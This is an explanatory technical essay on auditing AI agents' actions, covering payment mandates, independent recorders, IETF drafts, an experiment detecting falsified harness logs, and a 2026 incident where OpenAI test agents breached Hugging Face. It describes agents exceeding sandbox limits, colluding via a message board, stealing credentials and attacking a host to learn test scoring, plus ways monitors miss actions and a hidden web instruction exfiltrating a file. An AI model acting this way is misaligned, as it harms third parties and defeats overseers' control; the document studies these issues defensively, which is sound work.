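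| Checkout Receipt | Merchant | The merchant accepted or rejected this mandate | Whether the merchant delivered |
| Payment Receipt | Payment processor | The processor accepted or rejected this payment | Whether the purchase was what the user wanted |

In a dispute, the examiner verifies the mandates, recomputes the hash of the checkout and confirms that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If the merchant later demands $380 for the printer, its own signed checkout shows $280. If the user complains that the printer can't print in colour, the open mandate shows whether the user asked for colour. If the mandate specified only "a printer under $300", the purchase complied with it, even if the agent ignored a request for colour in the chat.

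AP2's description of the combined documents as a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction" is a little strong, because the protocol lets verifiers rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's credential. The evidence that the user approved a purchase may then come from the company that supplies the agent, which has an interest in showing that its agent stayed within its limits.

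AP2 also has the fair exchange problem. It requires the merchant to return a receipt, but a dishonest merchant could take the mandate and not send one. The Payment Receipt helps because it comes from another party and goes to more than one recipient. If the payment method allows reversal, the buyer may also get the money back. If the merchant doesn't respond, that can also hold up an honest agent, because AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. The rule is meant to stop an agent from using the same authority twice.

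The specification leaves storage and retrieval of the documents to others. The Checkout Mandate and its receipt may be available only from the agent or the merchant, the two parties most likely to be in dispute. The documents cover only purchases made through AP2, so there would be no mandate if the agent typed a saved card number into an ordinary website.

### Who can misreport

A provider that keeps an ordinary log can omit, alter or invent entries on its own. If customers sign their requests, the provider can't invent an instruction from a customer unless it obtains that customer's key. It also can't alter or deny what it has already acknowledged if the customer holds a receipt. It can still refuse to issue a receipt, return false results or sign a false statement about an action.

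The operator normally can't change the provider's log, unless the service lets an account's administrator delete entries or switch logging off. But it can influence what the log contains by giving the agent an employee's account, removing correlation identifiers, or sending the action through a service that keeps poor records. It can also discard receipts or claim that someone stole the agent's key.

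The agent can cause a misleading entry without altering the log, for example by acting through a user's browser, which the log then attributes to the user. A user who shares an account with the agent can blame it for an email that the user sent. An outsider with the agent's stolen token can also send requests, which the provider's log will record accurately except for naming the agent as the sender.

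If the operator and the provider collude, they can sign matching accounts of something that never happened. AP2 makes this easier in one respect, because it allows a single company to fill several or all of the roles. When one company signs in several roles, its signatures don't provide independent accounts of the purchase.

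## A record written by a third party

A service can record only what reaches it, and it may later end up in a dispute with the customer whose agent it recorded. A recorder with no part in the transaction avoids that conflict and can cover several services at once. Some recorders called "independent" observe the agent's actions themselves, while others store whatever the harness sends them.

| Where the recorder stands | What it can record | What it misses | Whom the reader has to trust |
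|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway on the agent's network path | Requests and replies that pass through it | Actions on the agent's own machine; traffic by other routes | Whoever runs the gateway and controls the routing |
| Operating system beneath the harness | Programs started, files opened, connections made | What a remote service did with a request | The machine's administrator |
| Monitor beneath a virtual machine | All messages and other inputs to the machine | Whether unsigned inputs were genuine | The senders' keys and a reference copy of the software |
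| Model provider | Each prompt it receives and each reply | Whether the harness ran the tool; calls to other models | The model provider |
| Depositary | The data it receives and the time | Anything nobody submits | The depositary for the time, the original writer for the content |

### On the network path

The firm's mail gateway handles only email, but a general gateway, or proxy, can relay an agent's requests to a bank, a code host and the model itself, and log each one before passing it on. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) lists such a proxy among the ways to capture an agent's session. The proxy doesn't need the harness to report anything, but it records only the calls that reach it.

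Most of this traffic uses TLS, the encryption protocol for secure web addresses. A gateway that relays the traffic without decrypting it can log the destination, time and size of a request, but not the recipient of an email. To log the recipient, it has to decrypt the request and encrypt it again for the service. It can then also read the agent's passwords and alter the request.

The operator can close other routes with a firewall that allows outgoing connections only to the gateway. Giving only the gateway the services' credentials is stronger, because an agent that found another route still couldn't log in. Even then, the gateway would record nothing if the agent deleted files on its own machine.

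### Beneath the harness

A recorder in the operating system can cover those local actions. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, built one for coding agents using eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. It works in three stages:

1. Probes on the encryption library copy messages to the model before encryption and replies after decryption.
2. Other probes log the programs that the agent starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes.
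3. A separate program links actions to replies. It checks whether the acting process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether a filename or command in the reply also appears in the action.

A second model then reads the combined trace and looks for suspicious behaviour. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page got an agent to send a system file to an outside server by presenting this as a step in building a program. AgentSight captured everything from the page visit to the transmission in 521 events, which it merged into 37. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%.

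AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an action can escape it. If an agent schedules a job for an hour later, the operating system's scheduler will start it, so the job won't descend from the agent, and the delay is far longer than half a second. AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes with the exchange that led to it, and passes the label to any process that later opens or runs the file. In a case study, it traced a scheduled job's network connection back to the original request.

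The labels slowed the agent by up to 8%. They could also spread to unrelated activity or miss a link, and Bao and colleagues have not measured how often either happens. Their evidence that the tracing works consists of two case studies.

Zheng and colleagues describe the points they monitor as "tamper-proof". That may hold against an agent without administrator rights, but an operator with those rights can remove the probes or install a modified version. A kernel recorder is therefore independent of the harness but not of whoever runs the machine.

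### A monitor that nobody has to trust

Moving the recorder one layer lower puts it beyond an agent that has gained administrator rights. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the program that runs it, called a hypervisor or virtual machine monitor, can log from outside. The operator normally controls this program too. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, found a way for an outsider to audit the machine without trusting the monitor. If a client wanted to audit the firm's agent, it would work like this:

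1. The firm and the client agree on a copy of the virtual machine, including the harness, and the firm runs it.
2. The monitor keeps a hash-chained log of every message in or out, along with unpredictable events such as the exact timing of interrupts.
3. It attaches an authenticator, the signed statement used in PeerReview, to each outgoing message. The recipients keep these.
4. The client obtains the log and checks it against the authenticators. The client then feeds the logged inputs into its own copy of the machine and compares the outputs.

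If the firm edits the log, the log no longer matches the authenticators. If the firm modifies the harness or the monitor in a way that changes the agent's messages, the client's copy produces different messages. Unlike PeerReview, the method needs no changes to the software under audit.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested it on the computer game Counterstrike. They examined 26 cheats from internet forums and concluded that an audit would detect all of them, though a determined cheater could redesign 22 of them to run outside the virtual machine. The game's frame rate fell by 13%, and the compressed log grew by about 148 megabytes an hour.

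As with PeerReview, the client can treat a hosted model's replies as inputs and replay only the harness. But the monitor's log can prove an incoming message is genuine only if the sender signed it. Without the model provider's signature, the firm could log an invented reply containing an instruction to send an email, and the replay would succeed. Ordinary mail servers also don't collect authenticators.

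The audit compares the machine with the agreed copy, including any bugs in that copy. In the game tests, the researchers had to disable software installation, because a replay would have reinstalled any cheat a player downloaded. Similarly, an agent that installed a malicious program could pass the audit, although the client might find the installation by examining the replay.

### The model provider's copy

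A provider that stores its calls has a record of what the agent asked to do. Many harnesses resend the conversation with each call, so the provider's copy also contains earlier tool results. This copy can be used to detect when a harness drops a reply from its own log. In tests by Dai and colleagues, the provider's copy matched their outside recorder's byte for byte.

The tool results in that copy still come from the harness. If an email arrived but the harness reports to the model that it bounced, the provider stores the false result. The provider also has no direct record of what a script did after the harness started it. If the harness switched to another company's model or one on its own machine, the provider has no record of that part of the work at all.

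The provider has an interest in the outcome of a dispute about whether its model misbehaved. When a developer runs its own model as an agent, the operator and the model provider are the same company, so the provider's copy isn't independent.

### A depositary is not a second writer

A depositary receives a record, or only its hash, and attests to when it arrived. The depositary may be a timestamping authority, a public log or a company that stores audit files. If the harness leaves an email out of its log before submitting it, the deposited record will lack that email too.

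*The Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026) defines a format in which an automated system reports what it believed, what evidence it had and who approved its actions. It is an Internet-Draft, a work-in-progress proposal submitted to the IETF. Clifford states that a timestamp on such a record doesn't establish that the record is accurate or complete, or that the system didn't discard a different version.

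Clifford also separates the claims a reader can verify from those the reader has to take on trust. A reader can recompute a hash, or check that the record doesn't list a refused action as carried out. But if an entry names an employee who approved a payment and gives a login session as the source, the reader can't confirm either from the record, even at the format's highest level, called "Verifiable".

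A depositary is more useful if someone refuses to proceed without a deposit. Kainan and Hershman propose this for software. A program attached to the harness uploads the session logs and a signed statement linking them to the resulting code change. A separate checkpoint blocks the release of code whose statement is missing or fails verification, so the developer no longer gains by deleting the whole statement. However, the log might still omit a step, and the check doesn't cover a session that changes no code, such as one that sends an email. Kainan and Hershman don't report any use of this design in practice.

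### Remote attestation

An operator may promise that its recorder runs a published, audited program, but the recorder's signature can't confirm this. As *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains, a signature shows that the software held a certain key, not what the software was. Remote attestation provides evidence of that from the processor. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out the basic parts, which for a recorder would work as follows:

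1. The operator loads the recorder into a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the processor isolates even from the operating system.
2. The hardware computes a measurement, typically a chain of hashes, of the code and data loaded there.
3. The processor signs a report of the measurement with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The reader checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one expected for the published program.

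If they match, the reader knows which program was running. This helps little unless someone has examined the program, because a hash doesn't show what the code does.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) applies the method to a wrapper that handles an agent's inputs, outputs and any tool calls. For each response, the wrapper returns a fresh attestation that contains a hash of the user's message and the response. The wrapper is public, but the agent inside it can stay private. The wrapper is meant to prove that a safety check ran, but a similar one could log tool calls. The operator couldn't remove the logging code without detection, because that would change the measurement.

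The reader has to trust the hardware manufacturer and the security of the chip. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) warn in *VET Your Agent* that attackers can extract keys from this kind of hardware, and an operator with such a key could sign a false report. Attestation also covers only the program and not the traffic, so an attested gateway can work perfectly and still have no entry for an email that took another route.

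### Notarised web sessions

When the harness contacts a payment service over TLS, both ends use the same secret keys to protect the messages. The harness can be sure that a reply came from the service, but it can't prove this to anyone else, because it could have written and encrypted the reply itself. *DECO* (2019) describes a way to prove where such data came from without special hardware or any change to the service. In the version that Grigor and colleagues use for agents, a notary takes part in the session:

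1. The harness and the notary open the TLS session together. Neither can complete it alone.
2. The harness can read the messages but the notary can't. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) adds that the service sees an ordinary connection.
3. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, which fixes its content in much the same way as a hash.
4. The harness gives an auditor the transcript, with passwords hidden if necessary. The auditor checks it against the notary's signature and the service's certificate.

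A notarised record can be made even when a service won't issue signed receipts. If the payment service replied "accepted", the operator could prove it even if the service later denied it. But the fair exchange problem remains, because the service could take the payment order and break the connection before replying, leaving no reply to notarise.

The delay grows with the conversation. In one test, a short call to the model Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.80 seconds directly and 2.46 seconds with a notary, but the 32nd message of a session took 6.61 seconds. A proxy inside a trusted execution environment took 1.97 seconds for a single message. But the proxy handles messages in readable form, so its hardware has to keep them secret. Grigor and colleagues therefore built a trading agent that used the proxy for public market data and the notary for calls to the model. In another variant, the notary relays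 the encrypted traffic instead of taking part in the encryption. This avoids a step that takes a lot of computation, but according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), attackers who can redirect internet traffic may be able to defeat it.

An auditor has to trust the notary not to help the operator forge a session, although several organisations could share the role. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the operator can also withhold transcripts or present old ones again, because their system doesn't prove that a transcript is recent. A notarised session is therefore good evidence of what a service sent, but it doesn't show whether there were other sessions. The notary's own records can't show this either, because the notary doesn't learn what the messages contained or which service the harness contacted.

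### The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz

The fullest plan for combining these parts is the Internet-Draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, dated 7 September 2026. It is a work in progress that the IETF has not adopted, and it expires after six months unless updated. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user needs to know which agent was at fault before asking for a refund.

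No central observer could easily follow a request through three companies, so each participant records its own behaviour. There are four main types of record:

- **Interaction records** contain prompts, replies, approvals and refusals.
- **Action records** describe a call at the point where it took effect.
- **Delegation records** show who passed what authority to whom, and with what limits.
- **Authorization transition records** show when a permission began, changed or ended.

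Services also record the outcome. A trace identifier travels with the request to link the records, and each record refers to an earlier event. In the flight example, the delegation records might show that the user's agent passed along a price limit but the agency's agent dropped it.

An auditing service, separate from the user, the agents and the tools, puts the records into a standard form, signs them with its own key and registers them with a public log. Kühlewind and Birkholz require this service to be independent because an agent's record of its own actions can be useful but can't, on its own, give a third party evidence that nobody can later deny.

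The draft uses attestation to show that a record is authentic, by identifying the software that produced it and its configuration, and public logging to show that the record existed as claimed, by making it hard to deny or replace later. An agency could still have two versions of an attested booking record and might show only the convenient one, while a publicly logged record could come from a modified harness. An auditing system may use either method, both or neither, depending on how strong its evidence must be. Neither method shows that the agency recorded every booking.

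In an alternative that needs no outside store, each agent keeps its own store and sends its records to the other agent's store over the connection they already share. According to the draft, this requires more trust in whoever runs the agents. Still, the airline would hold a copy of whatever the agency sent, so the agency couldn't easily change it afterwards.

The draft proposes an independent recorder or registration with a public log to counter the risk of collusion when an agent's host is also its recorder. It treats these as alternatives, but registration doesn't help if the host never created a record. An independent auditing service can also miss actions if it relies on the agent to report them.

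The draft assumes that the agent is untrusted and the audit store only partly trusted, and it relies on services' own records to corroborate the store. It acknowledges three limits. One is that services may refuse to keep records, which is a serious problem because the draft relies on them. If the airline kept no record of the request it received, the user might have only the agency's account of what the agency asked for. Another is collusion across every role, which would leave no participant with a contradictory record. The third is the alignment of the model, meaning whether it pursues the goals its users intend, because even a perfect record doesn't make a badly behaved agent behave better.

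### What the Sharif draft means by "independent"

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, another Internet-Draft and work in progress, proposes a single log format with five trust levels, L0 to L4. The levels depend mainly on how well others can verify the agent's identity. They also determine who should write the log:

| | Self-recording | Independent recording |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The agent | A gateway, a process alongside the agent or an external monitor |
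| Trust levels | Allowed at L0 and L1 | Recommended from L2 upwards |
| Label in the log | May be absent | Must identify the recorder |
| Signing key | The agent's | Preferably the recorder's own |

The label is useful because an auditor can immediately see what kind of account the log is supposed to be. But Sharif defines independence as separation from the agent, not from the operator. In the draft's own examples, the payment agent and the gateway that records it both have identifiers under one company's name, Acme. The claim that such a recorder has "no incentive to omit or alter records" is therefore too strong, since Acme may want to hide a mistaken payment whichever of its programs writes the log.

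An external monitor that "receives action notifications" also counts as independent. But if the harness sends the notifications, it can leave one out, and the monitor does little more than store what it is sent.

The signing rules also need fixing. One passage recommends that an independent recorder sign with its own key, but another accepts only signatures made with the agent's key. A verifier following the second passage would reject records signed as the first recommends.

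### Who can misreport

A recorder that the operator pays has a reason to please its customer. It could delete an entry on request, but the operator could also hide activity in less obvious ways. AgentLoupe, for example, has a user-controlled exclusion list to reduce clutter, and an operator could use such a list to hide a folder. An auditor should therefore ask for the recorder's settings and their change history. It would also help if the client or an insurer chose and paid for the recorder.

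A recorder could also show the client and the insurer different histories. Comparing checkpoints would expose this, but it would not reveal an email that the recorder left out of every copy.

An honestly written record can still mislead its readers if the agent's actions bypass the recorder. The agent might use a connection that doesn't pass through the gateway, or leave behind a job that the kernel recorder can't link to the agent. The operator can also avoid the recorder by running a second copy of the agent on an unmonitored machine. An intruder who takes over the recorder can invent entries and, if it is a gateway that holds the agent's credentials, send real requests in the agent's name.

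In Zhao's example, a kernel recorder on the agent's machine could have shown whether any program there connected to the mail gateway when the fourth email was delivered. If none did, and nobody had interfered with the recorder, the email must have come from another machine. The firm would then have to find out who else was using the agent's account.

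## Checking a harness's record against a second one: an experiment

A recorder outside the harness is useful only if someone compares its log with the harness's own. Dai and colleagues built such a recorder and measured how many false entries the comparison finds, and how many a hash chain or a careful reader can find in the harness's log alone. Their paper's title, *Hearsay*, comes from the legal rule that a party can't use its own out-of-court statement in its favour as proof that the statement is true.

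### Sixteen frameworks, none with an outside check

The researchers first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and cline. A framework passed if it kept an append-only, sealed log that an outsider could check against something the harness had not written. None passed. Three got partial credit for keeping a lasting audit log, although a reader had to trust the harness to use it. The other thirteen got no credit.

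On a finer scale, fourteen frameworks were at the lowest level, either because they kept no lasting session log or because the harness rewrites or deletes the log in normal operation. Two, aider and deepseek-harness, were one level higher, with an append-only log from a single writer. No framework reached the next level, which required a second writer outside the harness.

Claude Sonnet 5 did the scoring and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company scored all sixteen again and also passed none. Two people checked 33 other scores from the audit and agreed with Claude on 26, slightly below the audit's 80% minimum. They didn't check the scores on outside verification, so the main finding rests on models' reading of the code. The audit also leaves out Claude Code, because its source isn't public.

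The experiments that followed found a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. In 28 runs, the model GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 runs, were missing from the log. In 21 cases the model had made several calls at once, which SWE-agent doesn't allow, and in 14 it had added an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The harness reported these refusals to the model but logged neither the call nor the refusal. The researchers couldn't explain the other two missing calls.

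SWE-agent refused at least 35 of these calls, so its log mostly lacked attempts rather than completed actions. An auditor may still need a record of the attempts. If an agent tried to email a document to a newspaper and the harness refused on a technicality, the client would probably want to know. Nobody had tampered with these logs. Across all the experiments, the researchers classed 33 of 395 unaltered logs as misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

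### A hash chain over false entries

The main experiment ran five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) on fourteen coding tasks, twice each, for 140 runs. Eight tasks recreate faults from production systems in small, artificial projects. In one, a "dry run" option that should only preview changes writes them instead. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs. Every run used Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model and could last at most seven minutes.

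To test a hash chain, the researchers made aider falsify its log during 28 further runs. In fourteen, the harness left out the model's first reply. In the other fourteen, it added a paragraph the model had not written, in which the agent claimed to have re-run all the tests and seen them pass.

The hash chain over aider's log verified in all 28 runs, as expected from Zhao's proof that a single writer's log can't be shown to be complete from its contents alone.

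### What readers can tell from a log

An attentive reader might notice something wrong with an altered log. Three models read the logs of the 140 main runs and had to identify the fault the agent had been working on, say whether its change had fixed it, and quote passages in support. With each log, they received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, both of which the researchers had saved themselves. In a separate test, the models and a panel of people tried to tell altered logs from clean ones.

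| Reader | Named the fault | Share of its quotations it called corroborated | Share actually corroborated | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 86.7% | 68.8% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96.2% | 41.1% | 85.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94.0% | 48.4% | 48.7% | 20.0% |
| Human panel | 79% (11 of 14 runs) | Not measured | Not measured | 36.5% | 9.6% |

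The logs clearly helped the models diagnose faults. Given only the final code, the models named the fault in 3–17% of runs. The scores with the log may be slightly too high, because they are majority verdicts from three model graders. The strictest grader alone would have given Claude 72%, DeepSeek 59% and Gemini 49%. Human graders were also stricter, accepting 12 of 25 sampled answers, while the model majority accepted 18.

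A right answer can still rest on weak evidence. The researchers counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from something other than the agent's own words, such as a tool's output. One log, for example, contained a tool message showing that a test file was unchanged, followed by the agent's comment that all checks had passed. Only a quotation from the tool message counted as corroborated. By this measure, the models overrated their own evidence by 18 to 55 points.

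Even the lower figures are on the high side, because the harness had recorded most of the tool output and could have changed it. Only 16–22% of the quotations came from text that the harness had not written, and all of those came from the two files the researchers had added. Those files are good evidence of what the fault was, but they show very little about what the agent did between the start and end of the run.

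#### Finding an altered log

For the detection test, a script copied 115 logs and made one change to each copy. It deleted an entry in 46, rewrote one in 28 and added an invented one in 41. The first version of the script left traces, such as invented entries with no timestamp of their own. Claude, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, picked the altered one 83.7% of the time. After five rounds of repairs to the script, Claude's accuracy fell to 57.5%, which isn't significantly better than chance. DeepSeek's was still 60.9%. The readers in the main test saw only one version at a time.

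Twenty people shared the 230 copies, with three judging each copy and nobody seeing both versions of the same log. The readers caught fewer alterations than any of the models, but only Claude raised fewer false alarms than they did.

Gemini flagged 85.2% of the logs that contained a false entry, but it also flagged many clean ones. If an auditor had 1,000 logs, ten of them with a false entry, Gemini would flag eight or nine of the ten at these rates, along with more than 400 clean logs. Claude would flag about five of the ten and 50 clean ones. The researchers had replaced repeated passages in the logs with placeholders, which added about ten points to Gemini's false-alarm rate.

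Omissions were especially hard to find. Claude noticed 39% of omissions and 66% of invented entries, DeepSeek 22% and 80%, and the human panel 35% and 46%. An invented entry may clash with the rest of the log, but deleting an entry can leave a log with no visible inconsistency.

The auditor's question also matters. When the researchers asked Claude whether aider's logs were faithful accounts, it rejected all 14 that contained the invented test run, apparently because they held no test output to support it. But it also rejected 5 of 13 honest logs, and it couldn't reliably distinguish honest logs from those with a missing reply. When the researchers had asked only what happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented claim as the agent's report in all 14 cases. A model asked to summarise a log may therefore not warn the reader about a false entry.

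### A second writer and a comparison in both directions

Dai and colleagues built a recorder with two parts. One program copies the harness's log to a separate store as the harness writes it, so if someone later edits the original, it won't match the copy. The other records events itself, logging all traffic between the harness and the model through a proxy, as well as the programs that run on the machine and the files they change. Both parts write to an append-only log with a hash chain, and an outside authority timestamps the latest hash.

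With a second log, an auditor can reconcile the two in both directions, as Zhao recommends. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a rounding error on invoices, and the two logs afterwards look like this:

| Proxy's log | Harness's log | What is wrong with the harness's log |
|---|---|---|
| Model: "I'll run the invoice tests." | Model: "I'll run the invoice tests." | Nothing |
| Test output: "1 failed" | Test output: "1 passed" | Alteration |
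| Model: "I can't find the cause." | No entry | Omission |
| No entry | Model: "I fixed the rounding." | Fabrication |

An auditor who looks up each of the proxy's entries in the harness's log will find two missing: the failed test and the model's admission that it couldn't find the cause. An auditor who looks up each of the harness's entries in the proxy's log will also find two missing: the passed test and the claimed fix. Both comparisons reveal the altered test result, but an auditor who made only the second would never learn of the model's admission.

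*AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, similarly warns that sampling only the recorded items won't reveal missing ones. To find unrecorded sales, for instance, an auditor can start from the shipping documents and look for each shipment in the accounts.

The comparison detected the faults in aider's falsified logs. Searching aider's log for the proxy's entries revealed the missing reply in all fourteen runs with that fault, and searching the proxy's record for aider's entries revealed the invented paragraph in all of the other fourteen. Neither search flagged the other kind of fault.

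Other harnesses take more work, because each stores its log in its own format. The recorder needs only about 230 lines of code, but the search for fabrications also needs a rule for splitting each format into entries that a program can match. It needs exemptions too, because harnesses may legitimately log things that never reach the model. For example, when an agent submits its finished work, the harness may log a final tool result and make no further call to the model. Without an exemption, that result would look like a fabrication.

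Keeping a second record adds little overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call. In the experiment, the second record took 2.78 times as much storage as the harness's own log, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step and the recorder saved each version. If the recorder kept just one copy of the log, the second record would need little more storage than the log itself.

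The second log helped the model readers less. Given both logs, they named the fault about as often as they had with the harness's log alone. The share of their quotations that came from text the harness hadn't written rose by 12.4 points for Claude and 5.2 for each of the others. But for Gemini and DeepSeek, the overall share of corroborated quotations fell slightly. The second log seems to be more useful to a program that compares every entry than to a reader who picks out a few.

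### Fixing the rules before the test

In an early test, the researchers compared each altered log with a clean copy from the same run. No real auditor would have a clean copy, so they went on to test the method on one log at a time, using runs in which DeepSeek V4 Pro was the agent's model. Together, the two searches found 109 of 115 alterations:

- 43 of 44 omissions
- 28 of 28 rewritten entries
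- 38 of 43 fabrications

Under the final rules, the search for fabrications raised a false alarm on only one of the 115 unaltered logs. That figure is unreliable, because the researchers added several exemptions after seeing which of these logs set off alarms. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the search raised false alarms on 37 of the logs, including 27 of the 28 from SWE-agent. The count of 109 is more reliable, because exemptions can only remove alarms and so could not have raised it.

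The next test avoided this problem. The researchers published a hash of the rules before the first run, then ran aider, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, a model from a third company. They made 84 runs and altered 66 of the logs. The searches found 64 of the 66 alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewritten entries and all 19 fabrications. The search for fabrications flagged none of the 84 original logs. The search for omissions flagged 15, all from SWE-agent, but those logs really were missing tool calls.

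The original set-up didn't force the harness to use the proxy. In this test, the harness ran on an isolated network whose only way out was through the proxy, and it couldn't write to the recorder's part of the log. In 84 runs, no connection got out by another route. For traffic with the model, the proxy therefore came close to meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked.

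The researchers later applied the same rules to cline and opencode, with 28 runs each. Again no clean log raised a false alarm, and the searches found 52 of 56 alterations. Five of those were detected only after the researchers corrected the scoring program, which at first couldn't read opencode's log format properly. Across all five harnesses, none of the 140 clean logs raised a false alarm. This is a good result, but even if the actual false-alarm rate were 1%, about a quarter of tests this size would produce no false alarms.

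A check that is too lax to notice anything would also raise no false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers compared each of 199 honest logs with the proxy's log from a run of a different task, and the check raised an alarm every time. It also raised an alarm for all 190 logs that they could compare with another run of the same task.

In a harder test, the researchers gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the contents of the outside log, and asked it to add a false entry that would pass the check. This exposed a gap in the check, which they repaired. In a second round, the attacker also knew about the repair, and the repaired check caught all 50 attempts. It also raised a few more false alarms on earlier logs. The 109 and the 64 come from before the repair and measure the check's performance against a script that made changes without trying to evade it.

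### A harness that also misinforms the model

If a harness gives the model and the log the same false result, comparing the log with the model's traffic won't expose it. The researchers tried this with a modified version of mini-SWE-agent. Whenever the task's test failed, the harness replaced the output with a passing result, which it logged and sent to the model.

The recorder's other source, the operating system, exposed the false result. Every program returns a number called an exit code when it finishes, and a test program normally returns zero only if the tests pass. The recorder took this number from the operating system, where the modified harness could not change it. In 11 of 14 runs, a test failed and the harness replaced the result. The exit codes exposed all 11 replacements and raised no false alarms on 14 ordinary runs.

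The deception harmed the work less than the researchers had predicted. The agent fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs, even though every test result it saw was a pass. In the other two, Claude read the harness's log and correctly concluded that the fault remained. When Claude also received the outside log, it changed its answer to "fixed" both times. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a reader could mistake an outside log's faithful copy of a false message for independent confirmation.

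### The model provider's copies

The researchers ran the proxy themselves, which leaves room to doubt that its log is any better than the harness's. For the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, they could check it against a record outside their control, because OpenAI had stored a copy of each call to the model. They retrieved all 708 copies within 24 hours, and every one matched the proxy's log byte for byte. When they repeated the searches using OpenAI's copies instead of the proxy's, they got the same findings in all 84 runs.

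This is strong evidence that the proxy had recorded those calls accurately, but weaker evidence that it had recorded every call. The researchers looked up each copy by its identifier, so they would not have found a call that was missing from their list. To test for omissions, they would have needed OpenAI's complete list of calls for the account.

Copies may also be unavailable. For the later runs with cline and opencode, OpenAI returned copies of 426 of the 584 calls. All 426 matched, but the researchers had no outside copy of the other 158. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Delete chat completion*, a customer can delete stored calls, but only those the customer sent with a storage setting switched on. An operator with something to hide could delete the copies before an auditor asked for them. An auditor would do better to collect them as the agent works, or to have the provider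 send them directly.

### Short tasks and an honest operator

All of these runs were coding tasks of seven minutes or less. An agent that works for days produces a much longer log, and its harness may summarise or cut older material along the way. This happened on a small scale in the experiment, where two aider logs lacked a summary that the model had written and cline kept some long files only in shortened form. More such differences would mean more findings for someone to sort through, and probably more exemptions.

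Five harnesses are also a small sample, especially since each needed its own rule. If a new version of a harness stored its log differently, its rule could miss entries or raise false alarms until someone updated the rule. The strictest test of writing false entries during a run, rather than editing copies later, used only aider. Its logs in these runs were the simplest of the five, with a single exchange between user and agent.

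The most important assumption for a dispute is that the operator is honest. In the experiment, one team ran the harness, the proxy and the database that held the proxy's log. The method detected falsified harness records, but an operator who controls all three could change the proxy's log to match the harness's. The database blocks edits and deletions by the programs that write to it, but its owner can switch off that protection. This is a further reason for the client or an insurer to run the recorder.

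The recorder also covers only the traffic with the model and the activity on one machine. It doesn't independently record what the user typed, so neither search would expose an invented user request. Like other recorders on the agent's side, it can't record what a remote service did. If the firm in Zhao's example had used it, the proxy's log would show whether the model's output included a call for a fourth email. If it did and the harness's log had no such call, the harness had left it out.

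## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, as four sets of records show it

Dai and colleagues knew how many false entries their method had missed, because they had planted the entries themselves. Investigators of a real incident have no list of the false entries, and someone else often decides which records they can read. Both problems arose in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

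The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, intending each to work alone and without open access to the internet. Some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another on the server that supplied their software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into part of Hugging Face's production systems, took credentials and copied private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's incident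 report, the company found evidence of the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

| Record | Who wrote it | Who selected it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of about 1,300 agents | OpenAI's software | OpenAI, using keyword searches |
| Message board | The agents, on a server run by OpenAI | OpenAI copied it; the investigators read the entries that the agents had marked as messages |
| About 17,600 reconstructed actions | Hugging Face's systems and, it appears, an outside code sandbox | Hugging Face |
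| Scripts and data left on public websites | The agents, on a link-shortening service | Outside researchers |

### OpenAI's transcripts

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they noted in it any removals that mattered to their conclusions.

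During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. For the third, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained both the message board's name and the agents' prefix for messages. There were 1,196 of these, including some from the earlier set. This simpler rule gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of which steps mattered, but it leaves out any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

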